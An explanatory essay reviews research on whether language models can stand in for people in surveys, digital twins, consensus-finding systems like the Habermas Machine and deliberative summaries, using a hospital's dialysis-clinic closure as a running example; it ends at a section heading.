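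Imam also applied the model to a planned metro closure, which resembles the clinic's case more closely than an opinion poll does. Given a conventional estimate of how travellers react to delays, the model predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Without that estimate, it predicted 45%, and the length of the delay barely affected the prediction. The closure had not happened yet, so nobody could tell which figure was more accurate. The hospital board would probably have to work without such an estimate too, since it is unlikely to find a published one for what evening dialysis patients do when their clinic closes.

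### Moral disagreement

People who agree about the effects of closing the clinic may still disagree about whether it is fair. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reproduce such disagreement. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and rewrote them so that models would be less likely to recognise them. The resulting dataset had 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

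With only two possible verdicts, total variation distance is the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that call the behaviour acceptable. The GPT models did best individually, with an average gap of 25 percentage points, and pooling the answers of all ten models reduced it to 22. The models did well when nearly everyone agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 points, which is like reporting an even split as 84 to 16. Adding age and gender to the prompt did not improve on the GPT models' ordinary answers.

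The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of their mentions, compared with 35% for the people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of the people's.

Pooling models helps so little partly because they resemble one another. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on classic dilemmas and found that most emphasised preventing harm and being fair. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models from four companies consistently favoured care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. All of these models might therefore underrepresent the view of a nurse who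 opposes the closure out of loyalty to her patients.

Material from real people helped most. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values drawn from the reasons people had offered in similar dilemmas, the gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. This method requires someone to collect people's reasons first. The reasons in this study came from bystanders on one English-language forum, and the people who have to live with a decision may reason differently.

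The board would need to choose such material carefully. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked leading models about contested American issues. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. Adding arguments from published sources to the prompt often changed the model's position. If the board pastes in the finance department's case for closure and nothing from patients, its simulated patients could become more willing to give up the clinic.

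Models have done better at reproducing typical judgments. When courts ask what an ordinary, reasonable person would think, judges usually have to rely on their own intuition. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examined this standard by using language models to repeat three published experiments on lay judgment, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision took place in a fresh session, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

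The models reproduced several patterns in ordinary people's judgments that someone relying on legal textbooks would not predict. Both the models and people judged carelessness more by what people normally do than by the costs and benefits of a precaution. Both treated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair. Both also judged that a lie about what a transaction essentially is undermines consent more than a lie about another important feature, even when the second lie matters more to the person deceived. But the models were better at identifying which considerations matter than at estimating how much, and they exaggerated some effects and understated others.

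That gives the board a reason to use a model to find considerations but to distrust its figures. The two studies also differ in subject, since Arbel examines an ordinary person's typical judgment, whereas Russo and colleagues measured how people divide. A model can report the typical judgment well and still misreport how people divide.

### How deep the imitation goes

Neuman distinguishes three levels at which a model might imitate a group. At the first, it uses the group's vocabulary and familiar stories. At the second, it matches the group's average attitudes. At the third, it reproduces the structure of the group's judgments, including how members trade off one concern against another, where they disagree among themselves, and what changes their minds. Neuman argues that only the third level would justify treating simulated people as serious models of moral reasoning.

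Models reached the first level early. *Moral Mimicry* (2022) found that models adjusted their moral vocabulary to the situation, and when told to be liberal or conservative, they justified their views in terms typical of each side. But fluent vocabulary is weak evidence that a model knows what a group thinks, because outsiders can imitate it. Models reach the second level in some cases. They can often tell in which direction a group departs from the national average, and they are most accurate when given that average.

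There is much less evidence for the third. Arbel's experiments come closest, since they show models picking out the right considerations. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' moral answers varied too little and did not fit together as people's do. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 background facts and earlier answers from members of a Dutch survey panel. They then grouped the real and the simulated respondents into clusters of people who answer alike, and the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common.

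Neuman suggests testing models on people whose characteristics are usually associated with opposing views, such as religious progressives. At the clinic, one such person could be a nurse who would lose her evening shift but whose father is on one of the waiting lists. A model that imitates only vocabulary and averages would probably answer as a typical nurse or a typical relative would. To test the third level, researchers would have to ask real nurses in that position to make the same choice and see whether the model weighs the two concerns as they do.

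### Whose answers go missing

In the Dutch study, Jia and colleagues also compared predicted answers with those the panel members gave later. The predictions were most accurate on questions where answers varied little, and for people whose answers followed common patterns. They were least accurate on subjective questions and for people with unusual answers. Accuracy hardly differed by gender, age or type of household. This is reassuring about broad groups, but checking accuracy only by age and gender could hide poor predictions for people with unusual answers within each group.

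A simulated group is therefore most informative about familiar questions on which people mostly agree, especially when someone can check the model against a recent survey of similar people. A hospital could reasonably use a simulated group to identify questions in a draft questionnaire that are likely to divide its patients. It could also compare broad groups, if it treats the groups' ranking as more reliable than the percentages.

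The clinic's decision has few of these advantages. The question is new, the answers depend on what dialysis is like, and outsiders have probably written much of the text about it. The patients who would miss sessions are a minority, and a model is likely to understate the size of minorities. These errors would all make the patients look more united and easier to move than they are.

Even a handful of real answers can be more accurate than a poor simulation. If a large group splits 50/30/20, a random sample of ten people has an average distance of about 0.17 from the true split, compared with 0.20 in the example above. The sample also has an 89% chance of including at least one person who expects to miss sessions, and the board could ask that person why.

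## How well can a model answer for one particular person?

Suppose a hospital board interviews one of its patients, the bus driver, for two hours in March, and in May thinks of a question nobody asked him. Instead of calling him, the board could ask a digital twin built from the interview transcript.

If half of the evening patients would accept daytime sessions, half of their twins could accept them too, even if every twin gave the opposite answer from its patient. Researchers therefore compare each twin's answers with those of the person it imitates. The two main tests of this kind seem to contradict each other.

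### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. The study's November 2026 revision used Claude Opus 5.5 as the main model. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours, starting with their life story and moving on to topics such as race and experiences of arrest. Participants then completed a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions. They also played games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

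Repeating the survey matters because people do not always give the same answer twice. Participants matched their own earlier answers to General Social Survey questions 79.5% of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect a twin to do much better.

The researchers built several twins of each person by putting different information into the prompt. The simplest prompt contained only demographics, such as age, race and political leaning. Each twin answered 150 survey questions. The researchers dropped another 27 because they nearly repeated questions from the interview, and removed from the prompt any survey answer the model had to predict.

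| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Normalised accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest agreement. For the twins with both interview and survey answers, it is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 0.92. The 85% often quoted for this study is a normalised accuracy from the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o.

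The twin gets 27 answers in a hundred wrong, although a score of 0.92 suggests only eight. The division also obscures how easy many of the questions are. Giving everyone the most common answer requires no knowledge of any individual and still scores 0.75, and using demographics barely improves on that. The last column of the table is more informative because it uses the most common answer as its baseline. The retest is about 20 percentage points more accurate than that baseline. Demographics close one point of that gap, and the interview and survey together close between 13 and 14.

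The ratio also doesn't show whether the twin makes its errors on the same questions where the person's own answers change. The bus driver might waver between "very" and "fairly" worried about his wages, while his twin misstates a belief he has held for thirty years, and each counts as one mismatch.

Even so, the interviews clearly gave the model useful information about individuals, and most of the benefit did not depend on their length. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of the interview twins fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A short conversation that covers many subjects may be nearly as useful as a long one.

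### What the interviews did not fix

Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which simulated people differ from real ones across the whole sample. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt roughly halved seven of these distortions, compared with using demographics alone, but eliminated none of them.

The twins' answers still varied less than people's, with 87% of the spread. Their attitudes were also more closely tied to political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. A twin of a conservative nurse would therefore probably hold more of the typical conservative opinions than she does. In the five experiments, the twins typically reacted about five times as strongly as people. If the board used twins to test whether a letter of apology would calm its patients, it could greatly overestimate the letter's effect.

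The eighth distortion did not shrink. In the economic games, participants decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger or whether to trust another player with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from the participants' by an average of 0.27 for twins given demographics and 0.29 for twins given interviews and survey answers. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money.

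None of the interviewees said how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves and what they value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This matters here because the board wants to know what patients would do if the clinic closed, and an interview mostly shows how they talk about their lives.

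Three of the researchers, including Park, founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected its data before founding the company, but revised the study afterwards. To protect participants, the researchers have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot rebuild the interview twins to check them.

### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They published their plans in advance, then invited these people back for 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 answered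 the same questions for each person, with that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

This study gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Random answers averaged 0.629, and the model reached 0.734 with no information about the person. Fourteen demographic facts raised its score to 0.746. The full set of personal answers raised it to 0.748, but the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could be due to chance.

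The personal answers helped the model tell people apart. For each outcome, the researchers measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. The average correlation was 0.08 with no personal information, 0.15 with demographics and 0.20 with all the personal information. Even 0.20 is low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

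Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two patients of the same age and occupation rate how hard daytime sessions would be for them on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 4 and the other 6. A model that has only their demographics predicts 5 for both, so it is off by one each time. A model that has their full histories predicts 3 and 5. It is also off by one each time, but it correctly identifies which patient would find daytime sessions harder, which would help a board decide whom to ring first.

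### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the twins' errors. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no personal information, but 0.252 away from the answer of the person it imitated. So the flattening that researchers had found in simulated groups persisted even when the model had hundreds of facts about each member.

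Stereotyping makes this worse. The twins were closest to versions of themselves given only demographic information, at a distance of 0.132. So most of what the bus driver had told the hospital might make little difference to his twin's answers, which would largely be those of a typical man of 52 with his job and politics.

Representation bias makes twins more accurate for some people than for others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A board that relied on twins could understand its wealthier patients better than its poorer ones.

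The twins' answers also had ideological biases. They expressed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. If the board asked twins whether patients would mind a model speaking for them, the answers could easily make patients seem more accepting than they are.

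Finally, the twins were hyper-rational. Their answers drew on facts that their human counterparts did not know, and were free of many common errors of judgment. A patient may refuse home dialysis because he misunderstands what it involves, whereas his twin might accept it, since its answer draws on accurate information about the treatment.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. The 72.8% in the interview study and the 0.748 in the 19 new studies look alike, but the first is the rate of exact matches and the second includes partial credit for close answers. The correlations differ even more. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between participants' personality scores and those of their interview twins, calculated across each person's five traits. A twin can do well on this measure by following a pattern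 that most people share, such as scoring higher on one trait than on another. Twins given only demographics reached 0.73. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across people for each trait, as the other study did, the figure for the interview twins fell to 0.56. In the economic games, the same change lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11.

A correlation of 0.56 is much higher than 0.20, so the measure cannot fully explain the gap. The choice of model probably accounts for little of the rest. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by about four percentage points, but the demographic twins improved almost as much as the more detailed ones. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and found no clear improvement over GPT-4.1.

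The kind of data seems to matter more, specifically how closely it bears on the question. Conversation doesn't seem to be better than a questionnaire, since in the interview study, twins built from survey answers did just as well as those built from interviews. Opus 5.5 judged that a person's other survey answers stated or implied about 55% of the answers it had to predict. In the 19 new studies, by contrast, the model had to predict opinions from personality and reasoning tests that rarely touched on the same subjects.

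To check how much anyone could have learned from those tests, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the real answers of up to 650 participants and had it predict the rest. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the twins' weakness therefore came from limits in the data that a better language model could not have overcome.

The questions also differed in how new they were. The General Social Survey is decades old and social scientists have written a lot about it, so a model may have learned which answers tend to go together, even though it never saw these participants' replies. Many of the 19 studies used new material. In one of them, people tended to stay with a preselected option but the twins did not, although the twins showed the same tendency strongly in a famous older experiment. The board's questions about its own clinic would be more like the new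 material.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) supports the idea that relevance matters. The study built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey that wasn't designed for this purpose. Three small open-weight models received up to 766 of each person's answers and predicted 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. Personal data raised one model's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the 19 new studies. The gain was largest on questions that the model got wrong without personal data.

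These twins had an easier task in one respect. The 183 questions were randomly selected from the same survey. Many concerned work, income, housing or migration, and only about 4% concerned attitudes, values and personality. People's answers about their job often show whether they have a supervisor, but are a much weaker guide to whether they would think it fair to close a clinic.

### Can twins save researchers from asking people?

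Even an imperfect twin might reduce the number of people researchers have to question. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) define statistical substitutability as the extent to which twins can replace some of the human answers in a study without making its conclusions less reliable. It depends on the question, so twins that help estimate one quantity could be useless for another.

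The method starts with a group of people who have both answered the question and have a twin. Researchers measure how far the twins are off on average and use this to correct the predictions for people they have not asked. The correction can remove a consistent error. To make the estimate more precise, however, the twins must also predict who will answer above or below the average. At best,

saving = ρ²

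where ρ is the correlation between the twins' and the people's answers. In an experiment, researchers first subtract the average of each condition, so that ρ reflects differences between people who received the same treatment. A correlation of 0.20 could save at most 4% of the human answers. The German twins' 0.59 could in principle save about 35%, if it held for the question at hand. Both figures assume an almost unlimited supply of additional people who have twins but have not answered, which a clinic with forty evening patients does not have.

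Wang and colleagues applied this test to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using twins run on GPT-4.1-mini. One experiment concerned framing, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Framing shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But the correlation between individual people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so a twin's answer was almost no help in predicting the answer of the person it represented.

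The median correlation across the experiments was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. If a study has reached only 90% of its planned participants, twins can make up the shortfall only if the correlation is above about 0.32 (ρ² > 0.10). In 500 simulations per experiment at the original studies' size, the twins never made up the shortfall. A board that has questioned 90 of 100 patients should therefore call the other ten rather than simulate their answers.

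The twins may have lacked the right information, so the researchers also tested a subject where one known fact, a person's party, should help a great deal. They included it in the prompt and had models predict how Democrats and Republicans see each other and how they think the other side sees them. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. Newer models came closer to the true group averages, but the largest possible saving was still only 6.9%, and longer descriptions of each person did not reliably help.

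The bus driver's case has a more basic problem, because the board wants one man's answer and so has nothing to average. Correcting a twin's average error works for a group because mistakes that are too high offset mistakes that are too low. If the board had the driver's real answer to correct the twin with, it wouldn't need the twin.

### Right answers, reasons and choices never faced

A twin can give the right answer without representing why the person gives it. In the interview study, one participant described herself as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and Opus 5.5 treated this as a basis for inferring her view of the death penalty. The inference is sensible and may well be correct, but it relies on what liberals usually think. Her actual reason might be something else, such as her faith or a relative's wrongful conviction.

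On average, a person's transcript contained or implied 70% of their answers about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of their answers about social and moral attitudes. Just 1% of the attitude answers appeared explicitly. The twins' moral opinions therefore depended much more on the model's general knowledge than their factual answers did.

In moral deliberation, the reason behind a person's answer often determines what the board should do. If the driver opposes the closure because of lost wages, the hospital could offer to compensate him. If he is afraid of becoming the man who is always off sick, money would not help. A twin that answers "oppose" matches him in either case. A better test would change the facts and check whether the person's and the twin's answers change together, for example by asking both whether they would accept the closure if the hospital covered the lost pay.

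Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a test score means the same thing in two groups. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) checked whether each question on personality questionnaires was linked to its trait as strongly among digital twins as among people. No comparison between people and twins passed, and the link differed significantly for more than half of the questions. A person and a twin could therefore get the same anxiety score from different patterns of answers.

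Their results on decisions are more worrying for a hospital. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, because many would rather risk harm from doing nothing than cause harm by acting. Among the twins from five models, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. In another task, people estimated the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary figure, which usually pulls estimates towards it. Three of the models gave the correct number, 54, in more than 90% of cases. Newer models may do better, since DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 such effects and the others reproduced between five and seven.

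A choice that the person has never faced, such as the driver's dialysis at home or the shopkeeper's treatment, is harder still. The driver's own answer today would be a forecast of how he would cope, and he might change his mind after a week of training. His twin's answer would not show this uncertainty. In the economic games, people made the same choice two weeks later 53% of the time, while twins built from their interviews and survey answers repeated their choices 87% of the time when rerun. A twin's consistency is therefore not evidence that the person has made up his mind.

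Accuracy would not give a twin the right to speak for the driver. The interview study's participants agreed to let researchers simulate them for academic purposes, and they can withdraw that consent at any time for 25 years. The driver would have agreed only to an interview, so the hospital would need to tell him that it meant to keep questioning his twin.

If he agrees, the board should have the model quote the transcript passage behind each answer. The board can rely on his words where he has said, for example, that he cannot drive after a session. If the model finds no passage, or only a remark about his politics, its answer is a guess, and a phone call would settle the matter in a few minutes.

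## Can a model summarise people's views or argue for them in a group decision?

Suppose the hospital board writes to its evening dialysis patients about the closure, and ten of them reply. The board no longer has to guess what these ten think, but it needs something short enough to discuss. A language model can condense the replies in seconds, but it may leave out the point that mattered most to one of the patients.

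### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this task and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. As Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, explain, it works like a caucus mediator, who talks to each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. In their experiments, small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people, spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The steps were as follows:

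1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging from that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then see the leading candidates and rank them themselves.
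5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system repeats the process with the critiques added. The participants rank the revised statements and choose between the old winner and the new one.

The third and fourth steps simulate an election. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that would beat every other one head to head always wins. Two nearly identical candidates cannot split the vote and let a less popular one win.

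To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs with some training. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

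The critiques made the statements more popular. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers also had a version of the machine write new statements without seeing the critiques. Participants ranked these below the statements that used the critiques.

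The process also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When participants only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. The majority side grew somewhat more often than the minority side, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

That could mean the statements favoured the majority, so Tessler and colleagues checked whose opinions they reflected. They scored every text on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the proposal, then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's score. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

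This is good evidence that the machine does not write only for the majority. But the line shows only which side a text takes. If all ten patients oppose the closure for different reasons, a statement could leave out half of those reasons and stay at the same point on the line.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on traits such as age, ethnicity and region. Groups again moved closer together. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%, though views on Brexit did not shift. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts. If several patients wrongly believed that the daytime unit was full, the statement it wrote for the group could repeat the mistake.

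### What the follow-up added

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) begins with the reform of kidney transplant allocation in the United States. The reform took 20 years and involved repeated public consultations with patients, doctors and advocates, many of whom considered the resulting system fairer. A faster way to work through so many opinions would be useful, and the researchers discuss what could go wrong with one.

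Unfairness can enter the Habermas Machine in three places. First, the model that writes the candidate statements may never produce one that suits a minority, leaving the voting rule no such statement to select. The 2024 system avoided exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure variety. Second, the model that predicts how participants would rank the statements may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. The researchers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Third, the voting rule determines how much a minority's ranking counts.

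A system that maximises approval among thousands of people might settle on a short, bland statement that nobody could object to. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. Residents could check the statement at each stage, though nobody has yet shown that this works. Participants might also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way. They had little reason to do so in the experiments because no real decision depended on the outcome.

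*Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine does little for that side, since its participants never talk to each other. People may be more candid in private, but they get no chance to build trust. At the clinic, a patient with a day job might change what he asks for after hearing another patient explain why she cannot come at noon.

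### Ten patients and three objections

Suppose that seven of the ten patients have day jobs and write mainly about lost wages. The other three depend on carers who drive them to the clinic after work. If the evening sessions end, these three expect to start missing treatment. The model writes three candidate statements:

- **A:** Keep the evening clinic. If it closes, pay patients for the wages they lose.
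- **B:** Keep the evening clinic. If it closes, pay for lost wages and provide daytime transport.
- **C:** Keep the evening clinic, and do not close it until every patient has daytime transport.

The seven worry that paying for transport would leave less money for wages, so the rankings look like this:

| Statement | Seven patients with day jobs | Three patients who depend on carers |
|---|---|---|
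| A | 1st | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 2nd |
| C | 3rd | 1st |

A beats both B and C by seven votes to three, so it wins under the Schulze method. Every prediction in this example is correct, and A accurately describes what most of the patients want. But a board that reads only A could close the clinic, pay the wages and believe it had dealt with the patients' main concern, even though three of them would then miss dialysis, which can kill them.

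Nobody ranks B first or last. A rule that chose the statement whose lowest ranking is highest would select it. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried several rules, from adding up everyone's predicted approval to considering only that of the least satisfied person. Someone has to choose a rule, and that is a moral decision about how much a majority's convenience may count against a minority's danger.

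The three patients could object to A in the critique round, and the 2024 results suggest that a revised statement would probably give their objection more space. But the same seven voters would then vote on the revised statements. The critique round also requires the patients to write again, and someone exhausted after dialysis may not manage it.

### Do summaries keep minority views?

Many organisations would ask a chatbot for a summary instead of holding the election. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well this works. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five models summarise samples of them. They then asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion on one of the questions and rate a summary, including how well it represented what they had written. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model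 to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents an opinion. They then used it to compare 18 language models.

To study minority views, they put two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, to 1,000 people each. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were less representative of those who said yes than of everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in their overall scores.

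The researchers also identified minority opinions by looking for texts with unusual content, rather than from what people said about themselves. The average gaps were then 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 when they split the opinions at random.

The groups picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. People who felt they were in a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, for example by saying that they needed more data on tariffs. People with unusual views often didn't realise they were unusual, such as one person who welcomed tariffs for restarting public conversations about race. At the clinic, a patient who assumes that everyone has trouble with transport may mention it only in passing, and a summary could easily leave it out.

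These gaps are averages from an imperfect measure. The scoring model's judgments correlated with people's at about 0.48, which is moderate, though much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model. The scores can show that minority opinions tend to lose out, but the board cannot rely on them to check whether a particular patient's objection was dropped.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites this study and recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation instead of by user satisfaction. Average satisfaction could be misleading for the ten patients, because the seven who would be very satisfied with A would raise the average. It would be more useful to ask each patient whether the statement contains their most important point, and to send the board every "no" along with the missing point.

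### A list with a guarantee

The board could also ask for several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a model to write a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another, with a guarantee about whose views it must represent.

Each person is matched to one statement, and each statement represents roughly the same number of people. With n people and k statements, a group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve its own statement. If everyone in such a group would rate the same possible statement "excellent", then at least one of them must be matched to a statement that they rate "excellent" or better. The same holds for every other level of the scale. Fish and colleagues call this property balanced justified representation.

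With ten patients and a list of three statements, n/k is 3.33, so a group needs four members to qualify for the guarantee. The list could leave out the three patients' transport problem without breaking it. With four statements, n/k falls to 2.5 and the three patients qualify. A patient whose concern nobody else shares would qualify only if the list had ten statements. The board should decide the largest group it is willing to leave without a guarantee before it decides how long the list should be.

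To build the list, the method looks for a statement that some group of about n/k people would all rate highly. It adds the statement, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. The method guarantees balanced justified representation only if the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In Fish and colleagues' tests, the model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time.

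The researchers tried the method on abortion policy, condensing the views of 100 Americans into five statements. They then showed the list to 100 other people and matched each person to a statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, so most of the benefit seems to come from having several statements. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a safeguard that does not depend on the model's predictions. Participants also vote on statements that other participants wrote, and the organisers reject the list if one of these statements reveals a large enough group that the list ignored.

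Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They proved a weaker guarantee that holds even when the model makes mistakes, but loosens as the mistakes grow. They also took the length of statements into account. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with two equally long statements makes the group look evenly divided. Under their rule, the nine would get nine tenths of the words. In a 100-word summary of the patients' replies, the three who need transport would get 30 words, which is enough to explain the problem.

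Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on patients' reviews of medicines and on suggestions from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For each set of texts, they took 100 alternative statements and counted how many revealed a group that a generated list had ignored. The share was 5% to 19% for their system's list and 13% to 65% for a list from a single prompt. However, these results rely on GPT-4o's estimates of how people would rate the statements, not on ratings from the reviewers or residents.

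### Writing on behalf of someone who is absent

All these methods need people to write something. Suppose one of the three patients sends in her opinion but is too ill for the critique round. A model could write the critique for her, which is almost exactly what Jarrett and colleagues tested. Their standard, that a stand-in should lead to the same collective outcome as the person would, can be written as

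discrepancy = max L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here π\* is how the real members of the group behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when a model replaces one or more of them. The outcome of the discussion is ω, and Q(ω) is its value to each member. E is the average over the ways the discussion could go, and L measures how far apart the two averages are. The maximum is the worst case over a chosen set of decision procedures τ and ways Q of valuing the outcome. A perfect stand-in would have a discrepancy of zero.

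The experiment used records of 1,662 discussions on the Habermas Machine, involving 2,290 people. Models replaced people only in writing the critiques. Each model received the person's real opinion on the question, along with what the person had written about other questions. The writing on other questions improved the imitation much more than demographic facts did. Another model then predicted how much each person would agree with the group's final statement. When models fine-tuned on such critiques replaced one or all members of a group, the predicted agreement of the people replaced was about the same as when everyone wrote their own critiques. Models without this training did noticeably worse.

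One real participant supported a tax on large fortunes but warned that too severe a tax would drive the wealthy abroad. The larger fine-tuned model (30 billion parameters) generated the same warning. The smaller one (one billion) generated only an endorsement of the draft, with praise for capturing the nuances of the issue.

That bland reply may have done little harm to the outcome. When a model replaced just one critique, the final statement was about equally close to the original whichever model wrote the critique. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard critiques that were unlike the rest. A model standing in for a lone dissenter can therefore pass the test easily, because her own objection would also have had little effect.

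A stand-in can also produce the same outcome as the real person while giving different reasons. Suppose the absent patient would have written about transport, but her stand-in complains that the wage payment in statement A is too low. A wins by a wide margin in either case, so the discrepancy is zero. But her own critique would have told the board that a third patient cannot get to a daytime session, while the stand-in's shows only that someone wants more money. A board relying on the stand-in would therefore plan daytime transport for two patients instead of three.

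The formal standard can detect this difference, but only if at least one of the procedures takes reasons into account. If a patient could block any statement that would cause her to lose access to treatment, the real patient could block A, but her stand-in's complaint about wages could not, so the outcomes would differ and the stand-in would fail. The experiment used only one mediator, so it doesn't show how the models would do under such a rule. Jarrett and colleagues developed their models to simulate discussions and do not recommend using them in place of people who are accountable for decisions.

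### Habermolt and delegated discussion

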